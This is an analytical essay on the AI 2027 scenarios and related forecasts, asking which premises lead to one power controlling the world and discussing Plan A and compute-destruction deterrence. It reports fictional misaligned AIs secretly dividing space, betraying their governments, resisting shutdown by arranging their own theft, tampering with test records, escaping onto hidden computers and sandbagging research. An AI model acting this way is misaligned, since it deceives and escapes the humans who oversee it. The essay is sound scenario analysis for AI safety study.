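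This also casts doubt on the governments' reasons for agreeing. In December 2027, neither is convinced that technical mechanisms can guarantee the other's honesty. Seven months later, both accept a treaty that depends on such mechanisms, partly because the AIs make a compelling case for it. The mechanisms have probably improved by then, but the AIs have also become much more persuasive.

### Why the stronger side would deal at all

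Waiting until it can take everything would be dangerous for Safer-4, though it might gain more that way. Its side has five times as much computing power as its rival, and the lead is growing. But according to Fearon's account of shifting power, if DeepCent-2 knows that it will soon be helpless, it has a reason to act now, and it can urge China's leaders to go to war. By waiting, Safer-4 would risk a nuclear war for a part of space that its human principals may not need for centuries.

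DeepCent-2 also has something valuable to offer. It advises the Chinese government and is part of the country's military, so its cooperation could hand China to the Americans without a war. The Americans would have to give up little in return, because they care a great deal about who governs Earth and DeepCent-2 doesn't.

July 2028 is a good time for DeepCent-2, the weaker AI, to make its offer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* concludes that a commitment device between humans and AI is most likely to work if they set it up while the weaker party still has leverage. The same reasoning applies to two AIs. DeepCent-2 can still do great damage in 2028, but once Safer-4 could disarm China with little effort or loss, it would have little reason to give DeepCent-2 anything in return for its help.

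Agent-5's reasons to make a deal are less obvious in the race ending, because its lead is larger and it has no human principal who fears a war. But Gatlen, who doubts the merger, gives a 70% chance that DeepCent's AI would have enough influence to make a contract worthwhile. That AI could persuade China to threaten American laboratories or bomb datacentres, or convince the world to shut both AIs down. Agent-5 has already shown that it would rather accept a delay than a small risk of losing everything, so it might well make concessions to remove this risk.

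If Agent-5 found an easy and reliable way to disable its rival, it would probably do so and take sole control by conquest. If neither AI could win or make a binding deal, the world might stay divided between them for a long time. Humans could lose in either case. A commenter in the 2023 discussion points out that the conquistadors Cortés and Pizarro fought rival Spaniards while conquering the Americas.

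The slowdown ending depends more on the deal. If DeepCent-2 stayed loyal to Beijing, or decided to keep China as its base, the committee would still face a state with its own superintelligence and nuclear weapons. The committee could then gain sole control only by outgrowing China or fighting it, and China was already considering war to avoid being outgrown.

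## Finding the premises each ending depends on

Single control depends on ten premises, one of which is a binding deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues never list them, so the table below reconstructs them from the story and its appendices. "Stated" means the authors describe the result in AI 2027 or in later discussion. "Inferred" means the result seems to follow from what they wrote.

| Needed in | Premise | What happens to single control without it | Basis |
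|---|---|---|---|
| Both endings | Takeoff is fast | Followers stay close, and control probably stays divided for longer | Inferred |
| Both endings | There are few serious contenders | More powers have to join the deal, and one of them may defend humans | Partly stated |
| Both endings | AIs can align their successors | Nobody can build a reliable enforcer, so two powers may remain | Inferred |
| Both endings | Hard power passes to AI-run industry and armies | Human armies can still block whoever directs the AIs | Partly stated |
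| Both endings | Deals bind | Two powers remain, or one defeats the other | Inferred |
| Race only | Both leading AIs are misaligned | It depends on which AI is aligned | Stated for one case |
| Race only | No human body stops them | Humans keep control, which may still end up in one place | Stated |
| Slowdown only | Alignment succeeds in the United States | AIs take control, much as in the race ending | Partly stated |
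| Slowdown only | Alignment fails in China | Two governments remain, each with a loyal AI | Inferred |
| Slowdown only | The United States consolidates its computing | OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent falls from five to one to two to one, and its American rivals carry on | Numbers stated, result inferred |

### What a two-month lead is worth

Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much progress a small lead represents. In September 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, whose progress multiplier is 50. At that rate, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in two months as it would in 100 months, or about eight years, without AI help.

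Eight years is probably too high even on the scenario's own numbers. The multiplier was only 25 in August, and if it rose smoothly to 50 over the two months, the lead would be worth about six years. The eight-year figure also leaves out the half of AI progress that comes from more chips. A multiplier of 50 makes AI progress as a whole only about 25 times faster, so the lead is worth about four years of overall progress.

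DeepCent is accelerating too, so it doesn't need eight years to catch up. With its August multiplier of 10, it would cover those 100 months of progress in ten months, and with a multiplier of 50, in two. A follower with equal chips and equally good AIs would repeat each of the leader's steps two months later, so its lag in calendar time would never grow. In AI 2027, DeepCent falls slightly further behind, mainly because it has fewer chips. In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, but its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

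Diminishing returns also limit the lead. An appendix to AI 2027 describes a case in which human researchers would reach the limits of a line of research after five to ten years. AIs with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. At a multiplier of 50, they would take about 37 to 73 days, close to the length of OpenBrain's lead. The leader would then slow down, and the follower would reach the same limits two months later. The eight years are therefore a temporary advantage unless the leader finds a new line of research, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5, or does something irreversible before its rival catches up.

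The length of the lead relative to the whole takeoff matters most. In AI 2027, AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything in about a year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At five times the speed, takeoff would last about ten weeks, and DeepCent would have barely started when OpenBrain finished. At a fifth of the speed, takeoff would last five years. The other American companies, six months behind, would then trail by a tenth of the takeoff, which is less than the sixth by which DeepCent trails in the story. A slow takeoff could therefore make serious contenders of companies that AI 2027 treats as having little chance.

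The shape of the growth matters too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours before AI 2027 appeared, Vitalik Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The worst case is a sudden leap that lets one developer find every other improvement before anyone else.

A simple formula shows how a constant lag can go from harmless to decisive within a year. Suppose an AI's capability is 1 divided by the number of months left until its takeoff peaks, and the follower is always two months behind the leader. When the leader has 12 months left, the follower has 14, so the leader is about 1.2 times as capable. With two months left, the leader is twice as capable, and with half a month left, it is five times as capable. No real AI could follow this formula to the end,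 because its capability would become infinite.

### How the authors forecast the takeoff

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that an AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and estimate how quickly later milestones follow. They guess how long humans alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need to reach each milestone from the one before. They then shorten that time using a multiplier that rises from one milestone to the next.

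| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date | 80% range | Worth of a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | none | 10 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 4 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 42 years |
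| Superintelligence | 2,000 | none | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 333 years |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as before, but its later rows are mostly theoretical because diminishing returns would set in long before 333 years. The four years in the first row don't account for a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The medians add up to about 118 years of human research in 13 months.

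The multiplier of 25 comes mostly from informal surveys. Suppose everyone at OpenBrain worked 30 times faster with the same chips. Each person would then have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate would cut the hourly pace of research to 22% of normal. Research would still go about 7 times faster overall (30 × 0.22). They then multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and lower the result to 26 because identical AIs share blind spots. A similar survey gives 24. A third method, which adds up separate sources of speed, gives 417, which they reject because it feels too high.

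There is less evidence for the next milestone. Eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters, answered a survey on how much better the best researchers are than the median researcher. The median answer implied that better judgement about experiments alone would make research 3.25 times faster. A superintelligent researcher is by definition above the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best, so its research speed multiplier is about ten times higher, or 250.

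The largest disagreement is about a number called *r*. Each time researchers double the total work done on AI algorithms, the AIs' own research output doubles *r* times. If *r* stays above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is 4, while Tom Davidson's latest estimate was 1.2, and researchers at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, think it is probably close to 1 or below. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the lower estimates mainly measure efficiency and undercount new abilities. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This is a persuasive example of a ceiling on human ability, but it doesn't show that *r* is as high as 4.

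Two of the forecast's medians are also shorter than those of the professional forecasters whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted. The forecast's medians are 0.3 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher and another 0.3 years to the superintelligent researcher, compared with the professionals' 0.55 years and one year. According to a December 2025 disclaimer, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Superintelligence arrives even earlier in the story, in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

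The same events could happen in 2031, so a later start doesn't by itself change who ends up in control. But Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would expect a slower takeoff if superhuman coders came later, since a hard first step suggests that the next ones are hard too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. By Kokotajlo and colleagues' reasoning, that delay makes it more likely that other projects will be close behind the leader.

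### Buterin's objection and Kokotajlo's reply

Buterin's doubts about the bioweapon attack come from a broader question in *My response to AI 2027* about what happens when both sides get AI superpowers instead of just one.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) quotes Buterin's most concrete example, which is that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, and that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story.

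He doubts that such a rival would exist, because he expects power to be too concentrated by then. The leading AI could arrange mergers or drive other companies out of business with better products. He also fears that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to take more than three months.

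The slowdown ending gives a rough check on that last number. In January 2028, Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October 2027, so alignment has set OpenBrain back about three months. OpenBrain uses hundreds of researchers and half the world's AI computing power, so a smaller company would probably take longer. On these figures, even a company that started level with the leader would be only just close enough to help.

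Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag seems fine, since rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and so would an AI takeover. He sees this as a reason against merging all the companies into one project. Davidson and Kokotajlo are both partly right, because they describe different stages of the takeover.

Davidson's point works well against a physical attack, which needs factories and robots, but less well against political capture. In the race ending, Agent-5 wins over the committee and most of Washington within about two months, before it has built any factories. So a friendly AI that arrived in mid-2028 would find officials who already trusted its rival.

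The two also disagree about whether a misaligned AI could get away with withholding good defences. Davidson suggests asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising projects, and treating any great idea the AI missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo answers that experts rarely agree on what an organisation obviously should be doing, so the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. The test seems worth running, but it would work best on an AI that isn't yet much better than the experts.

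Adding more companies wouldn't necessarily help. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski points out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden, Davidson's co-author on AI-enabled coups, expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Ten misaligned AIs could in principle build one enforcer as two do, although bargaining would be harder with more parties. Extra contenders protect humans only if at least one has different loyalties and is close enough to the leaders to affect the outcome.

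### Successors, armies and domestic rivals

If AIs couldn't align their successors, Agent-4 might delay Agent-5, as Gatlen suggests. It might also build an Agent-5 that served neither Agent-4 nor OpenBrain. An AI would then still take control, but for its own purposes. In the slowdown ending, the chain of trust from Safer-2 to Safer-4 would break.

The deal would probably fail too, since binding an AI to a treaty takes the same skill as aligning it to a Spec. The premise that deals bind therefore depends on the premise that AIs can align their successors. If both premises were false, there would probably still be two centres of power until one won a war or pulled far enough ahead.

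Hard power depends on a separate premise about how quickly robots can be built. If they took ten years longer, whoever was in charge would still need soldiers and missile crews to obey. In the slowdown ending, the President would keep his advantage over the rest of the committee for longer. In the race ending, Agent-5 could still rule by persuading generals, but a general who changed his mind could stop it. Each country could also destroy the other's datacentres, so neither would have sole control.

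The American merger helps to produce an aligned AI as well as a single American project. Without it, OpenBrain would have only twice DeepCent's computing power, and the five trailing American companies would each keep an average of about 6% of the world's total. AI 2027 attributes OpenBrain's recovery after the slowdown to its massive advantage in computing power. With a smaller advantage, OpenBrain might recover slowly or not at all. It would also find it harder to spend 40% of its computing budget on alignment while DeepCent was level with it.

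The race ending's last premise is that no human institution stops the AIs, whereas in the slowdown ending the committee does. But stopping a misaligned AI doesn't by itself put one group in control. If the President had accepted the General Secretary's offer of a pause in November 2027, both governments would have kept their armies and their unfinished AIs, and power would have stayed split between them for as long as the pause held.

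### Four combinations of aligned and misaligned AIs

The remaining premises are about alignment in each country. "Aligned" here means that an AI obeys the government or committee that is supposed to command it. AI 2027 describes two of the four combinations:

| | Chinese AI aligned | Chinese AI misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **American AI aligned** | Two governments, perhaps under one enforcer (inferred) | The committee has single control (slowdown ending) |
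| **American AI misaligned** | Agent-5 alone, or Agent-5 and the Chinese leadership under a deal (inferred) | Consensus-1 has single control (race ending) |

The slowdown ending requires OpenBrain to align its AI and DeepCent to fail, a combination that may be less likely than it looks. The two companies train similar AIs, and DeepCent's descend partly from the stolen Agent-2, so both should succeed if alignment is easy and fail if it is very hard. AI 2027 does give a reason for the difference. DeepCent suspects that its AI is misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, and it has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August. The Party therefore orders it to use a quick method that seems promising to everyone present. This is believable, but the result could change if China stole the American method.

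Suppose instead that only the Chinese AI is aligned. The misaligned AI is then the stronger of the two, unlike in the slowdown ending. DeepCent's AI could warn Beijing about Agent-5, and Beijing could warn Washington. But in the slowdown ending China dismisses a similar American warning as a trick, and American officials who depend on Agent-5 would probably do the same. China could then attack American datacentres while an attack might still work.

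Agent-5 could also make a deal. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 sells out China for little in return because it doesn't care who governs Earth. Agent-5 might sell out the United States for the same reason, leaving China's leaders in charge of much of Earth while it took most of space. The terms would be worse for humans than those the Americans get in the slowdown ending, because the humans would be on the weaker side. If Agent-5 could win at an acceptable risk, it wouldn't need to offer anything. Kokotajlo's fear about a six-month lag applies here, although DeepCent is only three months behind in November 2027.

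### Two loyal AIs and two rulers

The case where both AIs are aligned to their own governments is the most important one AI 2027 leaves out. In the slowdown ending, America gains control of China because DeepCent-2 betrays the Chinese government. A loyal DeepCent-2 would tell Beijing whenever Safer-4 approached it, put down the 2030 protests if China's leaders asked, and refuse to help with a coup.

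The two governments would also find it easier to make an honest treaty. Each could trust its own superintelligence to examine the design of Consensus-1, whereas in the slowdown ending China relies on an AI that is lying to it. Each side would still have to watch for sabotage, because an AI loyal to one government might deceive the other. But neither AI would have a reason of its own to betray its government. In February 2028 Safer-3 lists a compromise with China as one of the President's options, and that option looks much stronger if both AIs are loyal.

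Whether the result counts as single control depends on what the treaty covers. If Consensus-1 only prevents the two countries from attacking each other and divides the resources of space, the world would have two rulers, with the committee in charge of America and the Party in charge of China. Neither could replace the other, though both would be subject to one enforcer that neither could remove. If the treaty also settled taxes, borders, the rights of AIs and most other large questions, the enforcer would come close to Bostrom's singleton. The committee and the Party would then decide only what the treaty left open, and nobody could amend it.

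A narrow treaty seems more likely, because neither government has much reason to give up authority at home. Such a treaty might also make both regimes more secure. A Chinese leadership with a loyal AI and a guarantee against foreign attack would have little to fear from its own people, and so would an American committee that had decided to keep its power.

Two rulers is only one possible outcome. The President chooses the most aggressive strategy in February 2028, and the United States has five times as much computing power as China. If its lead grew quickly enough, the United States could disarm China before any treaty took effect, leaving the committee in sole control. China might start a war to prevent this. A treaty is most likely if takeoff is slow enough for China to remain dangerous while the two sides negotiate.

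### Which premises set the number of controllers

Fast takeoff and the small number of contenders leave only two centres of power. If takeoff were much slower, or several companies stayed within a few months of the leader, there would probably be more than two in 2028. In the slowdown ending, the government also reduces the number of contenders by ordering the American companies to merge.

Going from two powers to one requires more premises. Neither side wins outright in either ending of AI 2027, so the final step depends on a binding deal, on AIs that can build a reliable enforcer, and on that enforcer having the forces to overrule armies. Without any one of these, two powers could last for a long time, though a large enough lead could still let one conquer the other.

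Alignment and the committee's vote mostly decide who is in control. Consensus-1 rules if both the American and Chinese AIs are misaligned, and the committee rules if only the Chinese AI is. If the American AI is aligned and DeepCent-2 is loyal to China, the slowdown ending loses the betrayal that leaves one power in control, and the two governments would most likely share control of the world.

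## Changing the premises: scenarios with more contenders

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is the only American company that matters, because its domestic rivals trail it by at least three months. Gatlen's 2025 reply disputes that premise, and the AI Futures Project itself dropped it in two scenarios published in 2026. One is a forecast in which two other American companies stay a month behind OpenBrain. The other is a plan to keep dozens of companies at the frontier.

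### The case for several strong American companies

Gatlen finds it inconsistent that DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind hardly appear. Scott Alexander defended having a single leader by arguing that most industries have one and that a fast takeoff magnifies small leads. Gatlen replies that, by the same argument, DeepCent should have fallen far behind too.

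AI 2027 has a partial answer. DeepCent is close because it stole Agent-2 and because the Chinese state gave it most of the country's chips, and an American rival can't count on either. But Gatlen says rivals can catch up legally by studying OpenBrain's released models, reading its papers and hiring its staff. Elite researchers are also scarce, and no company can quickly hire many more, which keeps the leading companies level. This is a good argument for the years before AIs do the research. Once they do, the shortage of human researchers no longer holds the leader back, and the number of chips matters more.

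Gatlen also doubts that a president would force Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI into one project, because all three have a lot of political influence. In the slowdown ending, the rival chief executives agree to merge because they get a share of control. The merger is therefore more plausible if powerful people bargain for it than if the White House orders it.

Another of Gatlen's arguments would help the followers. Gatlen gives a 21.3% chance that Agent-4 would believe, after one month's work, that it could align Agent-5 well enough. If it didn't, Gatlen gives a 58.2% chance that it would stall for at least three months. Together these guesses imply about a 46% chance of a delay that long (0.787 × 0.582). DeepCent, which is two months behind, and the nearest American rivals could catch up in that time, unless their own AIs stalled for the same reason.

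### Four companies and an AI that resists shutdown

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a closer race. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, trail OpenBrain by one month, and DeepCent starts more than six months behind. The other main change is that Agent-4 doesn't accept its shutdown.

Competition for customers puts powerful AI on the market early. In mid-2027 a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. The model had identified the risk but hadn't reported it to the engineers. Congress passes a law that lets the Department of Energy test the leading models, and NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its computing from 4% to 9%. Elaris has kept its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals have. It uses NeuroMorph's research to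 build Elara-3, which turns out to be mostly aligned.

OpenBrain spends 3% on safety and ends up with the misaligned Agent-4. Agent-4 expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. Inside DeepCent, the copy allies with the company's own misaligned AI, Deep-1. They have no enforcer like Consensus-1, but the alliance holds because neither AI can seize power alone, so neither gains by betraying the other.

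The American companies combine too. In October NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the new company. The President then has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its records, and the human experts find the results ambiguous, but the President shuts Agent-4 down because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". In November he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and a new Oversight Committee takes charge.

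By this time copies of Agent-4 are running outside both countries. Agent-4 offers the leaders of several dozen states protection from American domination. Washington threatens any country that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions, offers 15% of America's AI computing to countries that accept inspections, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries refuse the American terms, including Russia, India, Brazil, Pakistan and Iran. They start by giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks, but as tensions rise many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. Max Harms had predicted much the same if a scandal in AI 2027 led to a shutdown.

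In December Iranian drones strike an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2, DeepCent's improved AI, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and that this chance will shrink as Elara-3 improves, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of America and its allies, along with freedom to act as it chooses on Earth. Elara-3's side is stronger, but it accepts only a quarter of space because a war would kill a great many people and it might lose everything.

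The three AIs design a Consensus-1 to enforce both this secret deal and a public arms control treaty. The special chips will take almost a year to make, so the signatories first shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing. The four questions then have these answers:

| Date | Who commands the strongest AIs | Who holds hard power | Who could still stop or replace them | Whose interests are served |
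|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain in name, with two American rivals a month behind | The governments | The President, or China by force | OpenBrain's, and increasingly Agent-4's |
| November 2027 | Deep-2 in China, with the Oversight Committee close behind | The governments, though Agent-4 and Deep-2 control some of their weapons | Each side could block the other | Deep-2's, Agent-4's and the committee's |
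| December 2027 | The committee, narrowly | The same | Each side could block the other | The same |
| End of 2028 | Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips | The governments, under a treaty they can hardly break | Probably nobody | The committee's on Earth, all three AIs' in space |
| Later decades | Consensus-1, with Elara-3 serving America | A world government led by the United States | Nobody | America's and its allies' on Earth, all three AIs' in space |

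As in the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI betrays the Chinese government, and authoritarian regimes fall. The other countries that hosted Agent-4 learn too late that the AI has betrayed them too.

The two extra American companies don't add parties to the deal, because by November the government has merged them and OpenBrain into one project. The third party is Agent-4, which survived its shutdown. The extra companies do change who benefits, because one of them has a mostly aligned AI ready when OpenBrain's turns out to be dangerous. America therefore doesn't have to build one from scratch while China catches up.

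The allies vote on anything that might give the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, which looks like a real limit on the committee. But the allied members apparently get no say in dividing up space, the largest decision anyone makes in the story, because only the highest levels of the American government know that Consensus-1 will also do this.

### Problems with using a story as an experiment

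Besides changing the number of companies and Agent-4's behaviour, the scenario makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important. These last three changes also affect the ending, so it is hard to tell whether Elaris succeeds because more companies give more chances of success or because the author made the problem easier. The author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates to avoid complicating the comparison further.

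The return of Consensus-1 is only weak evidence that different starting points lead to the same place. The author took the idea from AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped to choose what happened in the new story. Writers who share an idea about how AIs could make a binding deal will tend to use it when their characters need such a deal. The author was still surprised by the similarity, having first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, both of which ran into problems.

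The author also says that the deal could plausibly have fallen through, leading to an attempted takeover and a world war. In the story the deal holds, largely because that outcome is easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, which would have left a single party in control without any deal.

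One reader objects that neither the public nor the government would react so strongly to four deaths in a hospital, and guesses that it would take about 10,000 deaths. The reader cites polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that a significant part of the American public already takes the threat of an AI takeover seriously, more than most people in the field had expected. This weakens the objection but doesn't show that four deaths would provoke such a reaction, because a worried public can still forget a small accident within a week.

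Writing out a story in detail helps to find missing steps. Kokotajlo now concedes that the slowdown ending was flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. The new scenario's author realized that the early inspections would work only if somebody had invested in the equipment beforehand. Neither discovery shows how likely the ending is. A writer decides what every government and AI does next, so a story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that real people would follow it.

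### What happened in about 100 tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises partly avoid this problem, because different people make the decisions. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project has run about 100. Most begin a few months before AI research is fully automated and cover about a year in six or seven turns.

By the end, the world usually has superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. Countries and companies hand them more and more authority to beat each other. Whether the AIs take over depends heavily on the person playing them, who decides whether they are aligned. If they are, the outcome depends on which humans control them.

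In one game the alignment work succeeded, and the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. European governments and many Americans tried to stop them, apparently without much success. The players reached the two-ruler outcome that AI 2027 leaves out, seemingly without a Consensus-1.

Three or four games ended less neatly. An AI escaped, and the shock led countries to shut down most datacentres and plan a slower restart together. Meanwhile, the escaped AI kept hiding and moving between small groups of computers, and the United States, China or both ran a secret project on smuggled chips. When the games stopped, the escaped AI was the most intelligent mind on the planet but was short of computing power, and the countries that held almost all of that power were afraid to use it. Nobody had sole control, and Kokotajlo says it isn't obvious who would have won.

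In another game, misaligned AIs deliberately slowed their research because they couldn't work out how to align their successors to themselves, while the humans urged them to go faster. Gatlen had predicted this behaviour for Agent-4.

These games are weak evidence about how often each outcome would occur. They start from AI 2027 or a modified version of it, so we should expect their results to resemble it. The unusual outcomes are more informative because they show that games with the same premises can end with two rulers or no clear winner.

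### Plan A and the four alternatives

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 recommendation, proposes a way to avoid both of AI 2027's endings. It describes the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration of power, which is harsher than the original text, where it was left open whether the Oversight Committee would give up its power.

The AI Futures Project's reason for the judgement is that whoever wins the race probably won't have much of a lead or slow down to make the AIs safer, so humans will probably lose control. If the AIs turn out to be aligned anyway, the project expects a tiny group or a single person to command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. It also expects some of the options those AIs present to amount to taking over the world. The winners would therefore have the opportunity to take over, but calling the result irreversible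 also assumes that they would take it.

Plan A tries to prevent anyone from having those months alone. In 2029 the United States and China agree to forbid a runaway takeoff, and AI improves at something closer to its historical pace. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

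The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The new chips and the ones they find all go into datacentres that the other side can inspect. Companies must publish how they train their AIs, including the logs of their training runs, but customers' conversations stay private. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AIs of that level to work on alignment.

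Dozens of companies can then catch up, because they can read the leader's methods and because a six-month lag is no longer decisive when AI takes years to make the progress it makes in a few months in AI 2027. Each country still regulates its own companies, so the plan doesn't create a global regulator.

Kokotajlo doesn't think having many companies is enough, because a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy. Open training records would make it harder for these leaders to give their AIs secret loyalties, and in the slowdown ending would also have exposed the instruction for the public's AI to make people feel better about AI.

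The authors compare Plan A with four other courses. The right-hand column is mostly an inference from what they describe:

| Plan | What the United States does | Who stays in contention |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race at full speed | One to three companies, and perhaps soon one |
| C | Races China, but gives up a few months of its lead for safety | A few companies, mostly American |
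| B | Does the same and also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage | Fewer still, unless China strikes back |
| A | Makes a deal with China that keeps AI slow and research public | Dozens of companies in many countries |
| S | Joins other countries in stopping all new AI development | Nobody builds superintelligence while the ban lasts |

In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because Washington won't let China check that America is keeping its promises. Kokotajlo admits that Plan S might prevent concentration of power even better than Plan A. He prefers Plan A because he doubts that Plan S's complete ban would last, and because Plan A makes progress on alignment while it lasts.

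The authors don't expect the government to choose Plan A. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors gave it a 3–15% chance, while Kokotajlo recalled a range of about 5–20% in his interview. A column by the company Timewell reports that the authors consider Plan D the most likely, at 25–50%.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

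Plan A has a dangerous side effect, which Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. While the deal holds back research, countries keep building chips, so the world has about 100 times as much AI computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make a takeoff about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would once have lasted a year would be about 25 times faster and take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same takeoff would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

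If the deal collapsed, small leads would matter again. In a two-week takeoff, a lag of less than three days would matter as much as DeepCent's two-month lag does in AI 2027. Within a week of the collapse, one company could be far ahead of all the others that had been level with it under the deal.

Mutually assured compute destruction is the authors' answer. Each country would be able to destroy the datacentres that the other had built since the deal, so a government that broke the rules would expect to lose them. There are two ways to arrange this, and the authors recommend both:

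- A country's new chips work only while they keep receiving a coded message from its rival. If the rival stops sending it, they shut down.
- Each country builds its new datacentres abroad, within its rival's reach. In the authors' example, America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so that either could lose its chips without an attack on its own soil.

The name is a deliberate reference to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a related idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI alone. Their version relies on AI projects already being fairly easy to sabotage. Plan A makes the datacentres vulnerable by agreement, and is meant to make destroying them less likely to start a war.

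Figures from Forethought show how much the deal, and its collapse, would change the balance of power:

| Share of the world's AI computing | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040, with the deal in force | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| After the new chips are destroyed | 80% | 8% | 12% |

No country has a majority under the deal, which makes single control much harder to reach. Destroying the new chips would bring back America's ten-to-one advantage over China, because each country keeps a reserve equal to what it had before the deal. The race would then restart with the old distribution of chips but far better AI, since everyone would keep what they had learned in the meantime.

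### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Davidson's main worry is that a government might not want to destroy its rival's chips even after catching it cheating. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter governments from punishing a cheat. If America broke the deal, China could destroy the American datacentres and lose its own, or do nothing and keep them. By 2040 those datacentres would support much of the economy. The cheat's chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or it could soon rebuild.

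China would have another reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction would cut its computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. America would therefore improve its relative position by carrying out the threat. This makes the threat more believable coming from America than from China, although America is more likely to win a race.

Kokotajlo replies that the damage ought to be enormous, so that governments don't destroy each other's computing over a tariff. They would do it only to stop something that frightened them even more, and would settle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that this could fail. A new American president might announce that the alignment problem was solved and go ahead, and other countries might not be frightened enough to wreck the world economy. Even then, he argues, the world would have gained several years of open research, and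 governments that expected to be conquered would still act.

This is a reasonable defence against misalignment, because extra years of research help even if the deal ends badly. It is less convincing as a defence against one party taking control, because the other governments would have to judge, perhaps within days, whether America intended to share its superintelligence, and they could not correct a wrong guess.

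More contenders make the threat harder to use. In Davidson's example, Europe has caught up and put some of its datacentres within America's reach and some within China's. America could no longer stop Europe alone. It would have to trust China to help, and China and Europe might cheat together. Spreading AI widely protects against a monopoly while the deal lasts, but it also lets more projects break the deal and possibly win.

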